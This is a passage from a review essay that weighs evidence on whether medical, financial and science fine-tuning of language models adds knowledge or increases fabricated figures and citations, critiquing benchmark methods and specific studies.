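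A tie doesn't prove that two models have equal knowledge, though, because nine of the knowledge datasets have between 100 and 310 test questions each, too few to reliably detect a gain of a few percentage points.

### How a tie becomes a gain

Jeong and colleagues also showed how a less careful comparison can show a gain where none exists. In an invented example, a medical model and its base model each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly when given the prompt that suits them best.

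Now suppose the tester chooses a prompt by testing only the medical model, then gives that prompt to both models. The medical model still gets 70 right, but the base model drops to 66 because the prompt's layout doesn't suit it. The medical model now appears four points better, although neither model's knowledge has changed.

A lead of 70 to 66 is small on a test of 100 questions. Suppose only the medical model is right on 12 questions and only the base model is right on 8. Another 100 questions could easily have split the other way. The bootstrap would give a range of roughly −5 to +13 points for the medical model's lead. That range includes zero, so the result is a tie, although a tester who compares only the two scores will report a win for the medical model.

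Statistical testing alone doesn't correct for the unfair prompt. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 2 to 6 points, making the result statistically significant even though it came entirely from the prompt.

Much the same happened with Clinical-Camel-70B. With three examples and a separately chosen prompt for each model, it beat its base model on none of 11 knowledge datasets, tied on 7 and lost on 4. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt they had chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on 6 and lost on none, even with the bootstrap still applied. On one of these datasets, the two models' chosen prompts had identical instructions and differed in layout mainly in their headings. Clinical-Camel's prompt put the word "Question" between asterisks with an equals sign after it, and the base model's put hash marks before it and a colon after it.

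Leaving out the bootstrap alone had a large effect. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that reads images, went from winning on one of eight datasets to winning on five. With both shortcuts, the medical models' wins on knowledge questions asked without examples rose from 8 of 89 comparisons (9.0%) to 66 (74.2%). On clinical notes, their win rate rose from 28% to 60%. These shortcuts are common. Jeong and colleagues list nine original papers on medical models, and none tested for statistical significance.

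Their own prompt search wasn't perfectly even either. Where a medical model's developers had recommended a layout for this type of question, Jeong and colleagues kept it and searched only over the worked examples. The search could then cover up to 110 combinations for the base model but only ten for the medical model. This may have favoured some of the base models slightly. But BioMistral, one of the medical models with a fixed layout, did better on the knowledge tests than any of the others.

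The same caution applies to finance. Caillaut and colleagues' three largest financial models outscored their base models in 23 of 39 English comparisons, but this count treats any lead in raw score as a win. It would probably fall if small leads counted as ties.

### What further practice brought out

The medical models did better in one part of Jeong and colleagues' study. In that part, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adapters to train both models in each pair on a dataset's training questions, then tested them on that dataset.

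| Test after fine-tuning | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

On knowledge questions, the medical models outperformed the general models in more than half of the comparisons and did worse in none. Their average gain was 1.6 percentage points, or about 20 more correct answers on MedQA's 1,273 questions. On clinical notes, both kinds of model did well after the training, and their performance was almost equal.

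Jeong and colleagues conclude that training on biomedical text gives a model a better starting point for learning to answer knowledge questions. This counts against the strongest version of their own argument, that a model gains nothing from such training. But the advantage is very small, and a hospital would have to fine-tune the model again to get it.

Sample size may also explain part of the contrast with the earlier tests. Jeong and colleagues left the nine small knowledge datasets out of this part of the study because each has only five training questions. The datasets they kept have between 500 and 4,183 test questions, which makes small gains much easier to detect. Some of the earlier ties could therefore have been small gains that went undetected.

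If each generation of general models has more medical knowledge than the last, medical training should help newer models less. There's a hint of this in the results. Both Meditron models and BioMedGPT-LM, all built on Llama 2, each won on three of the four knowledge datasets. Of the two OpenBioLLM models, built on the newer Llama 3, one won on two datasets and the other on one. But Clinical-Camel, also built on Llama 2, didn't win on any, and four datasets per model are too few to establish a trend.

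### Journal cases and clinical tasks

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) tested models on material that was probably absent from their fine-tuning data, to reduce the risk of leaked questions. It used diagnostic challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, along with practical tasks such as extracting information, summarising documents and assigning clinical codes.

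General models usually did better than fine-tuned ones, especially on tasks that weren't mainly about medical knowledge. On the journal cases, the larger models scored about the same, with OpenBioLLM-70B at 66.4% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 65% on the *JAMA* challenges. The gap between the smaller models was much wider. On the *NEJM* challenges, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%.

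Part of that 34-point gap may come from Meta's instruction training rather than from damage done by medical training. Jeong and colleagues list the plain Llama-3-8B as OpenBioLLM-8B's base model, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be the wrong model to compare with. Meta had also trained the Instruct version to follow instructions, which helps a model read a question and answer it in the expected form. The larger pair doesn't have this problem, since Jeong and colleagues list Llama-3-70B-Instruct as OpenBioLLM-70B's base, and the scores of those two models were almost equal.

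OpenBioLLM-8B did less badly against the plain Llama-3-8B. With three examples in the prompt, it tied on 61.5% of Jeong and colleagues' knowledge datasets, lost on 30.8% and won on 7.7%. That is still a poor result for the extra training. OpenBioLLM's developers haven't disclosed what they trained it on, so it's hard to say what went wrong.

Dorfner and colleagues also report that the biomedical models showed "a higher tendency to hallucinate". This is closer to the question of factual accuracy than the scores on the journal cases are, but the paper's abstract gives neither a rate nor a definition, so the size of the difference and the kind of error are unclear. The accuracy scores can't settle this, because a model that picks the wrong diagnosis from a list hasn't necessarily invented anything, and its score doesn't measure what it would have written without the list.

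### Missing knowledge or bad reasoning?

Kim, Jeong (a different Jeong) and colleagues (2025) did set out to measure hallucination in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They argue that a lack of knowledge isn't the main cause of the errors that remain, which goes further than the claim that general models know enough medicine.

The main tests came from Med-HALT, a benchmark with seven tasks. Three test reasoning by asking the model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, notice when none of the options is correct, or recognise that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory, for example by giving the model the title of a PubMed article and asking for its web link. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point.

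In the revised version of the study, Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. Google's MedGemma, one of the newer medical models, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

The gap is wide, but the models differed greatly in size and age. The first version of the study included the medical models PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all descended from Meta's early Llama models. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0, released between September 2024 and early 2025. Several of these were designed to work through a problem before answering. None of the medical models was built on any of them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of medical training.

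The age of the base model could account for much of it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) gives error rates, which it calls hallucination rates, for three medical models and one newer general model on a mixture of medical question sets. Arranged by the release date of the base model, they look like this:

| Model | Base model | Base released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | Llama 7B | February 2023 | 57.3% |
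| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 20.8% |

The error rate falls with each newer base model. Four models are far too few to separate the effect of the base model's age from the effect of medical training, but the same problem affects any comparison between a 2023 medical model and a 2025 general one. On the MedQA questions, PMC-LLaMA and Meditron were wrong about three quarters of the time, which is what random guessing among four options would produce.

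Med-HALT is also an odd test of medical knowledge, because four of its seven tasks require a model to give the titles or links of PubMed articles, which a doctor would look up. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the correct one, and took the general models' higher scores as a sign of deeper understanding. But their formula averages an answer's similarity to the correct option with its similarity to the question, so a model can raise its score by repeating the question.

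Their claim about reasoning comes from doctors' assessments of the models' answers. In the revised version, they attribute 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than missing knowledge. According to the first version, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise read answers about 20 NEJM case reports, marked the hallucinations and rated the risk of each one.

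The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. They were most reliable at diagnosis, with hallucination rates between 0% and 22% depending on the model. Rates for ordering events were as high as 24.6%. In one case, the model's answer left out that the patient's lactate level was far above normal, a warning that the tissues were short of oxygen.

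In mistakes like these, the case report contained the relevant information, but the model failed to use it properly. Training on more journal articles wouldn't obviously help with that. But Kim and colleagues gave the models a document in these tasks, so the results reveal little about closed-book answers, where a model can go wrong because it lacks a fact such as a dose or a contraindication. The five models that the doctors assessed in the first version were also all general models, and a medical model might make fewer such mistakes, or more.

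It's also unclear whether more reasoning would reduce hallucinations. Kim and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step consistently reduced them. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, a general model that reads images, at three sizes. At every size, the reasoning version recalled fewer of the relevant facts, and its hallucination score was slightly worse, by 0.018 to 0.034. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because prompting a model to reason is different from training it to reason, but the newer one makes it harder to assume that reasoning generally reduces hallucinations.

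### Newer models and free text

Defenders of medical training can reply that most of the specialised models in these studies are old. Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and concede that newer ones might do better. Medical models have improved since then. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives KMed-31B a score of 51.48 on the hardest health conversations in the HealthBench benchmark, ahead of every other medical model in its table. On MedXpertQA, a difficult exam, KMed-31B led the best other medical model of similar size by almost 27 points.

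That still doesn't show that medical training works better than it used to. General models have also improved a great deal, and a medical model gains from improvements in its base model. KMed's developers acknowledge that comparisons with other companies' medical models can't isolate the effect of their training, because the models weren't developed under matched conditions.

Newer comparisons with general models don't always isolate the effect of medical training. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) matches image-reading models by size. The general model LLaVA-1.5 beat the medical LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at 4 billion. The general model did better on all five types of medical image, and the paper calls the supposed benefit of medical fine-tuning "an illusion of progress". But models of equal size can still have very different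 training histories. Jeong and colleagues list an earlier version of LLaVA as LLaVA-Med's base, and MedGemma comes from Google's Gemma 3, which is unrelated to Qwen. The results are therefore a good reason to choose Qwen3-VL over MedGemma for reading these images, but not good evidence that medical training made MedGemma worse.

A more basic objection is that multiple-choice accuracy isn't the same as factual accuracy in free text, where a model can add a false statement at any point. Two models with the same exam score could differ a lot in how often they do this. Jeong and colleagues, who used only questions with fixed answers, acknowledge that a similar study of open questions might well find an improvement. KMed's developers likewise note that some of other companies' medical models tend to do well on exams and others on health conversations.

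A model writing free text must also notice when a plausible statement is false. *MedHallu* (2025) tests this with 10,000 pairs of medical questions and hallucinated answers. When the prompt included the relevant knowledge, general models could outperform medical ones at detecting the hallucinations. This fits the view that medical training adds little when the facts are already available, although detecting a false answer is a different task from writing a true one.

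Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3, its actual base, is the most useful way to address both objections. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* makes this comparison at two model sizes and scores diagnostic reasoning rather than multiple-choice accuracy.

| Change from Gemma 3 to MedGemma | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
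| Fact recall | −0.008 | +0.012 |
| Hallucination score (lower is better) | −0.064 | −0.020 |

Medical training hardly changed how many of the relevant facts the models recalled, as Jeong and colleagues would expect. But the hallucination score fell at both sizes, and more in the smaller model. This is only one family of models, and the changes are small, so some may be due to chance. If they are real, a general model could already know most of the medicine it needs and still make fewer false statements after medical training. Kim and colleagues' low scores for MedGemma are compatible with this, because they compared it with much stronger general models, not with Gemma 3.

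## The case that fine-tuning makes models fabricate more

Li and Liu argue that fine-tuning does harm because it weakens the tendency of good general models to leave out a fact when they have no source for it. Financial summaries are full of revenue figures, growth rates and cash flows. A model trained on many of them may learn that a summary should contain such figures, and then supply them whether or not they are in the source text.

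The main evidence comes from two studies published in 2026 that compared fine-tuned models with their base models. Li and Liu found a very large increase in invented figures in one small model they trained themselves. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested seven science models released by other developers and found a much smaller decline in factuality, with exceptions.

### A thousand examples of financial prose

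Li and Liu started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a general instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy, the "prose model", on 1,000 synthetic examples of summarising financial texts or listing their key points or risk factors. They trained another copy, the "mixed model", on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers and 2,000 calculations.

The training was light. The prose model trained on each example once, in batches of 16, so its adapter weights changed only about 63 times. All the training ran on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

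Li and Liu then asked each model to summarise 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from annual reports. Half of each group contained no absolute figures, although some had percentages. The automatic check found currency amounts with no source in the text in 5.4% of the base model's summaries, 82.5% of the prose model's and 90.8% of the mixed model's. The counts for each type of text are more informative:

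| Test texts | Base model | Prose model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no figures | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Real reports, no figures | 1 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Synthetic, with figures | 0 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Real reports, with figures | 14 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the mixed model, but its tables give 90.8%. It also gives the base model's rate of flagged summaries as 5.4%, but 15 out of 240 is 6.3%. Neither error matters much next to an increase of more than 75 percentage points.

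The strongest evidence comes from the 40 real excerpts without figures, where the base model invented an amount once and the prose model did so 36 times. Any sum of money in a summary of these excerpts must be invented. The synthetic texts without figures are weaker evidence because they closely resemble the training examples. The results for real reports with figures are the least reliable, since Li and Liu say that the base model's 14 flagged summaries had correctly copied amounts from the reports.

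Two annotators independently checked the models' summaries of 50 texts. They agreed on 88 cases of invented currency amounts, and the automatic check had missed one of them. It had also wrongly flagged seven summaries, and in six of those the base model had copied from a real report. The checks for bare quantities and for vaguer claims each missed nearly half of the cases the annotators agreed on, so the fine-tuned models' summaries probably contain more fabrication than the currency figures alone suggest.

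One excerpt, from the annual report of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue for fiscal year 2025 and contained no sums of money. The base model repeated the 142% and added no figures. The prose model gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. The mixed model also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11%, and added that net debt was stable. Both fine-tuned models left out the 142%, the only figure in the excerpt. For an investor, that omission may be the worst error, but the currency check doesn't count it because it covers only sums of money.

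### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

The fine-tuned models' fabrications were repetitive. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the prose model's summaries and 80% of the mixed model's, but in none of the base model's. The prose model gave USD 3.3 billion in 37% of its summaries. The mixed model gave USD 1011 million in half of its summaries, a figure the prose model never gave.

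Li and Liu call this "template injection". In their account, the base model shortens the text it is given, whereas the fine-tuned models fit the text to a standard financial story with slots for revenue, growth and cash flow, and fill any empty slot with a memorised value.

The stock phrase alone doesn't prove fabrication. All 80 of the prose model's summaries of the synthetic texts with figures contained at least one of the phrases or amounts that Li and Liu tracked, but only 47 contained an invented sum. In the other 33, the model presumably put a real figure from the text into its usual sentence.

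It's also uncertain whether the models had memorised the amounts. Li and Liu didn't trace them to particular training examples, and the repetition could have come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. If a model has learned that a sum of money follows "operating cash flow of USD", but the text gives no clue as to which sum, it will tend to produce the same one every time, even if that sum never appeared in its training data. An odd amount such as USD 1011 million looks more like something built up token by token than a figure from a company report.

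Either way, the fabrication is hard to filter out. Li and Liu suggest checking summaries for the known phrases and amounts before anyone sees them, which would catch most of it in these two models. But the mixed model also invented a sum in 16 of the 33 summaries that contained none of the listed phrases, and Li and Liu point out that a model trained on different data would repeat different phrases and amounts.

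### Better arithmetic, no more restraint

To test whether poor arithmetic explained the invented numbers, Li and Liu trained another copy of Mistral only on calculations. They gave this model and the base model 50 financial problems and allowed only a final number as the answer. The base model got none within 1% of the correct value. The arithmetic-only model got 16 (32%), including three exactly right, so the training had improved its numerical competence.

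The arithmetic-only model didn't write any of the summaries. The mixed model did, but Li and Liu rate its numerical competence as "high" without giving its score on these problems. So they haven't quite shown competence rising and discipline falling in the same model.

They go further and conclude that arithmetic training makes fabrication worse, because a model becomes more fluent with numbers without learning when to leave them out. Their results show that arithmetic training did not eliminate fabrication, but the evidence that it increased fabrication is weaker.

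The whole increase in summaries with invented sums from the prose model to the mixed model came from synthetic texts with figures, where the number rose from 47 to 76. On the other 160 texts, it fell from 152 to 142. In texts without figures, where restraint matters most, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The synthetic texts with figures were mostly short tables of numbers, and a model trained on calculations might calculate a new amount from one. The check would flag that amount even if it was correct.

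The mixed model also had three and a half times as many training examples as the prose model, so the extra examples, rather than the arithmetic, could have caused the difference. To test this, Li and Liu trained a control model on 3,500 examples of prose alone. It invented sums in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% for the prose model. They take this as proof that the arithmetic, not the number of examples, raised the mixed model's rate to 90.8%.

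But the control model malfunctioned. In all 27 synthetic cases that Li and Liu describe, it repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. They accept that this lowered the 64.6% figure but say it didn't affect the 26-point gap between the control and mixed models. That can't be right, because the gap is measured from that figure.

On an automatic quality scale from 1 to 5, prose training raised the score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and the score for extracting risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4. The score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, even though the training data included summaries. Each score averages only ten texts, and the scoring penalised unsupported numbers more heavily than poor style, so the low summary score partly reflects the fabrication already measured. A bank that tested only key points would have seen a clear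 improvement and missed the drop in summary quality.

General models show a similar trade-off when developers train them to reason. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using questions that can't be answered as posed. The reasoning models were less likely to decline to answer, even in subjects such as mathematics where training had made them more accurate, and they often made up the missing context. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in a comparison of seven reasoning models, and reduces it with a different training reward. Neither paper is about finance, but both make it more plausible that a model can get better at a task while getting worse at recognising when it can't be done.

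### What the training examples left out

Li and Liu tested a single small model, which was already old by 2026. They acknowledge that larger models may fabricate less, in which case the rates they found would be an upper limit. A larger model might also invent amounts that fit the company's size and industry, and these would be harder for a reader to spot.

The training data is a more serious limitation. As Li and Liu say, none of their calculation examples showed the model when it should not give a number. They also don't describe checking whether the amounts in the example summaries all came from the source texts. If some did not, the training taught the model to fabricate, and cleaner examples might not have done so.

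Li and Liu propose adding examples in which the right response is to leave a figure out. They also suggest a method that needs no retraining. The model would score each possible next token twice, once under the normal instruction and once under an instruction that encourages it to include specific figures. It would then choose its next token using an adjusted score:

adjusted score = normal score − α × score under the encouraging instruction

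The method would remove much of the advantage of a token such as the start of "3.3 billion", which the model favours whenever it is asked for figures. The number α sets how strongly the method penalises such tokens. Li and Liu haven't tested the method, and it could also suppress correct figures.

Two other financial projects did train models specifically to avoid fabrication, with better results. In *FiSTECH*, Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write financial reports from tables. They first taught it the style with 1,000 examples, expecting it to hallucinate at this stage, then trained it on 800 examples in which people had corrected its mistakes. On 112 questions, the finished model hallucinated in 7% of its answers, compared with 20% for the original GPT-3.5, and answered 85% correctly, up from 42%.

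This was a small test by employees of Accenture, the company that developed the method, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The corrections also had flaws. In one example from Roychowdhury and colleagues, the model's draft put a company's order backlog 30% above plan, and the corrected version put it 30% below plan, even though the only listed error concerned costs.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) describes a training method that rewards models for agreeing with the documents they receive. Faithfulness rose by 3.6 points for Llama 3 and 3.0 points for Qwen3 on one test set, and by 1.6 and 3.1 points on another. These gains are modest, but they are in the opposite direction from Li and Liu's result.

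The financial models that Caillaut and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of data made fewer incorrect claims than their base models, but two of the three became less faithful to supplied documents. So the effect of financial fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on which behaviour the examples and rewards encourage.

### Seven science models and their base models

Abu Ahmad and colleagues looked for the same problem in models that other developers had trained for scientific work. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each asking for a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept. The prompts cover 500 concepts from each of five fields: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. The models answer from memory and then give academic references to support what they wrote.

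The study covered 18 models, including seven science models, each paired with its general base model. None of the science models specialises in medicine or finance. Life sciences is only one of the five fields, and about half of its concepts are medical.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored factuality with an open-source version of FActScore that penalises very short answers. It checks claims against the relevant survey paper or, for the humanities, against articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy. The citation score uses the F1@K formula and requires five genuine references for full recall. It checks only whether a cited work exists, not whether the work supports the paragraph.

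| Base model | Science model | Factuality score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B | SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B | SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
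| Qwen3-8B | S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B | S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

Factuality fell in five of the seven pairs and barely changed in the two Tulu pairs. The average fall across all seven was 0.036, or less than one extra unsupported claim per 20 claims. In the study's overall comparison of general and science models, the difference was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores were normally distributed, a random paragraph from a general model would score higher than a random one from a science model about 54% of the time.

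The size of the drop varied with the type of training. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had continued pretraining on scientific text followed by supervised fine-tuning, and their scores fell by between 0.05 and 0.07. SciTulu and OpenScholar had only supervised fine-tuning, and their scores changed by about 0.02 or less. However, four model families are too few to establish a rule, and Li and Liu's model performed badly after supervised fine-tuning alone.

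Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for differences in training methods and data. In the SciLitLLM pairs, for example, the science model was trained to follow instructions partly on a collection of 3 million general examples, while the general model is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from their general instruction training rather than the science training.

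Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran VeriScore, which checks claims against web searches, on only three of the pairs because of its cost. SciLitLLM1.5-7B's score fell from 0.594 to 0.549, and SciTulu-70B's hardly changed. OpenScholar's rose from 0.604 to 0.629, although its other factuality score had fallen. They suggest OpenScholar did better because its developers designed it to work with retrieved papers.

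Neither score agreed closely with human judges, which makes the disagreement between them less surprising. Two people with a degree in each field assessed claims from a sample of 958. Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The FActScore version had a kappa of 0.05 with the human judges, almost no better than chance. VeriScore reached 0.27, but it had an advantage because the judges relied mainly on the search results it had used. The judges' agreement with each other was only 0.30.

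Random scoring errors would tend to hide a difference between models, so they probably didn't create this one, but a systematic error might have. The FActScore version counts a true claim as unsupported if the survey paper doesn't mention it. A science model that goes into finer detail than its base model could therefore score lower without making more mistakes.

The most consistent result is the decline in citation scores, which appears in all seven pairs. A researcher checked 115 references by hand and found that the automatic check was right about 90% of the time. But some of the decline comes from models failing to do what the prompt asked, rather than from more fabrication. SciTulu-70B gave an average of 2.1 references per paragraph, compared with 5.1 for its base model, so its score would probably have dropped even if the share of genuine references had stayed the same. S1-Base-32B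 produced no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 paragraphs, compared with 3 for its base model.

### Surer wording and lower confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that science models use more certain wording than general models but have lower internal confidence. They measured the wording with a tool that rates the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6. For internal confidence, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. An average of −0.097, for example, corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−0.097, or about 91%. The table shows every average converted this way.

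| Science model | Certainty of wording, base → science | Token probability, base → science |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7B | 4.77 → 4.82 | 85% → 80% |
| SciTulu-70B | 4.79 → 4.80 | 81% → 84% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 4.79 → 4.79 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 4.78 → 4.75 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 4.81 → 4.79 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base-8B | 4.85 → 4.91 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base-32B | 4.83 → 4.85 | 86% → 90% |

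Only two of the seven models, SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B, clearly showed both surer wording and lower internal confidence. Even in those two, the wording shifted by about 0.06 on a six-point scale, which few readers would notice.

Model size seems to matter more. Three of the science models come in two sizes, and in each case internal confidence fell in the smaller version and rose in the larger one. The overall comparison hides this. Its general group also includes two Llama 2 chat models, which had high internal confidence and are not the direct base of any science model. Without them, the average gap in log probability between general and science models shrinks from 0.032 to 0.013.

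Token probability is an imperfect measure of a model's uncertainty about a fact, because it can be low when the model has little uncertainty about the fact but several likely ways to word it.

General models also show a mismatch between stated and internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 general models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probabilities the models gave their chosen answers.

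Zhang and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models with versions that had only been pretrained. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for the others. A specialised model may therefore have inherited much of its overconfidence from its base model.

### Evidence from medicine

Neither Li and Liu nor Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested a medical model, and one of the better comparisons in medicine had the opposite result. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes tests designed to provoke failures and sorts medical hallucinations into seven categories, including outdated facts, fabricated references and distortion of supplied information. MedGemma did significantly better than its base model, Gemma 3, in every category. It also had slightly lower hallucination scores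 than Gemma 3 on diagnostic reasoning, although Kim and colleagues and *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* found that it did worse than general models other than Gemma 3.

The same tests found a smaller difference between medical and general models as groups, with hallucination rates of 64% and 67%. That comparison mixes models of different ages and sizes, so it's weaker evidence than the result for MedGemma and Gemma 3.

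Li and Liu suspect that a medical model could insert standard vital signs or laboratory values into a clinical summary, just as their own model inserted cash flows. The MedGemma results don't rule this out, since a model can improve on average and still fabricate details on one task. But they are evidence against the claim that domain fine-tuning generally makes models fabricate more.

The finance and science studies together support the narrower claim that extra training on a field's text can leave a model less reliable than its base model, even as its output looks more professional. They don't establish how often this happens or how severe it usually is. The very large effect comes from one small model trained on examples that never taught it restraint. The effect across released science models is small and uneven, and the main evidence for it is a score that barely matches human judgments.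 Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest several causes, including catastrophic forgetting and the difficulty of learning new facts through fine-tuning, but their study wasn't designed to separate them.

A hospital or bank can test a model directly for fabrication. Li and Liu recommend testing it on texts that contain no figures, and not using it for such texts if it invents amounts in more than 20% of its summaries. A hospital could do the same with clinical notes that leave out a dose. Running the base model on the same notes would show whether fine-tuning caused the fabrication. A few dozen texts would be enough to reveal a failure as frequent as that of Li and Liu's prose model, which invented a sum of money in 116 of 120 summaries.

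## Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or changes how a model answers

Much of the disagreement is about whether fine-tuning adds medical or financial facts to a model or mainly changes how it answers. Added facts should reduce errors in that field, while a change in how the model answers could increase or reduce them, depending on the kind of answers the examples train it to give.

Training on new facts may also make a model less factual. Suppose a training example asks where Benedict is, and the answer is "Hubbard County". A model that has never seen this fact gives the answer a very low probability, so training adjusts the weights to raise it. This may store the fact, but it may also make the model more likely to name a specific place whenever a question asks for one, whether or not it has information about the answer. Thousands of such examples reward the model for stating things it has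 no basis for, even if every answer in the training data is true. An example the model could already answer carries less risk, because training only strengthens an existing link.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with short factual questions about people, places and creative works. They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. These 170 answers placed each fact in one of four categories:

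| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but a random sample sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The training sets didn't contain the test facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

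The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. The harm came with longer training, up to 50 passes, as the model memorised the rest. Gekhman and colleagues found that a straight-line formula described the test accuracy well:

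accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is unknown. When the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0.05, so the formula gives 40.1%. When it has learned all the examples, U is 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%. The damage also spread to question types absent from the training set, but was less than half as large there.

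Those percentages understate the loss, because many of the test questions were about facts the model had never known. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

In this study, training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall results, better than training on HighlyKnown ones, because the model became more reliable on other facts it had only sometimes recalled. Fine-tuning could therefore make a medical model more factual without teaching it any new medicine.

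### How new facts displace old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model with 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies. As the model started learning facts about the people in its training data, it also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final drop in performance but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

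They trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table from names to facts. The attention layers, which select the earlier words the model draws on, hardly changed their behaviour. A toy network with no attention layers showed much the same forgetting.

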